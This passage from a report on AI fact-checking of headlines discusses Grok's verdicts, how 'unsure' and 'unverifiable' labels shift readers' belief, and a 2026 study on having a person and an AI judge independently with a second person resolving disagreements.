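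The same data show why a tool should confirm true stories as well as warn about false ones. Of the questioned posts on which Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51 percent true. Those verdicts may be wrong, but another chatbot agreed with most of a sample of them. If about half of the stories people doubt are true, a tool that rejects fakes but rarely confirms true stories will seldom give a useful answer about that half.

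An "unsure" label raised belief in false headlines in DeVerna and colleagues' experiment but lowered trust in them in both studies by He, Horne and Nevo. The wording may explain the difference. ChatGPT 3.5 often wrote that an event was possible but that it had no information, which leaves open the possibility that the story is true. "Unverifiable", from a chatbot that has just searched the web, sounds more like the headline failed a check. "Unverifiable" still did less damage to true headlines than a wrong "False", so a model that lacks evidence should abstain. Giving the reason would help, for example that the model's information ends before the event or that a search found no reports either way, though none of these experiments tested such wording on headlines. Longer accounts of uncertainty may not help, since one participant in Warren and colleagues' study found some of them "very contradictory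 and confused".

A platform with human moderators can also hide the verdict until a person has judged the headline. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with showing people the AI's advice, using ten datasets that included judgments of news headlines. In the study's procedure, a person and the AI judge separately, and if they disagree, a second person decides. This was more accurate than showing advice in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 points overall. People who saw correct advice that contradicted their own view adopted it only 34 percent of the time, while an independent second person sided with a correct AI 71 percent of the time. The procedure needs more labor, because the first two judgments disagreed in 22 to 49 percent of cases. It also did about 12 points worse than ordinary advice when the AI was wrong, so a platform would need to know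 how accurately its model judges true headlines before relying on this procedure.
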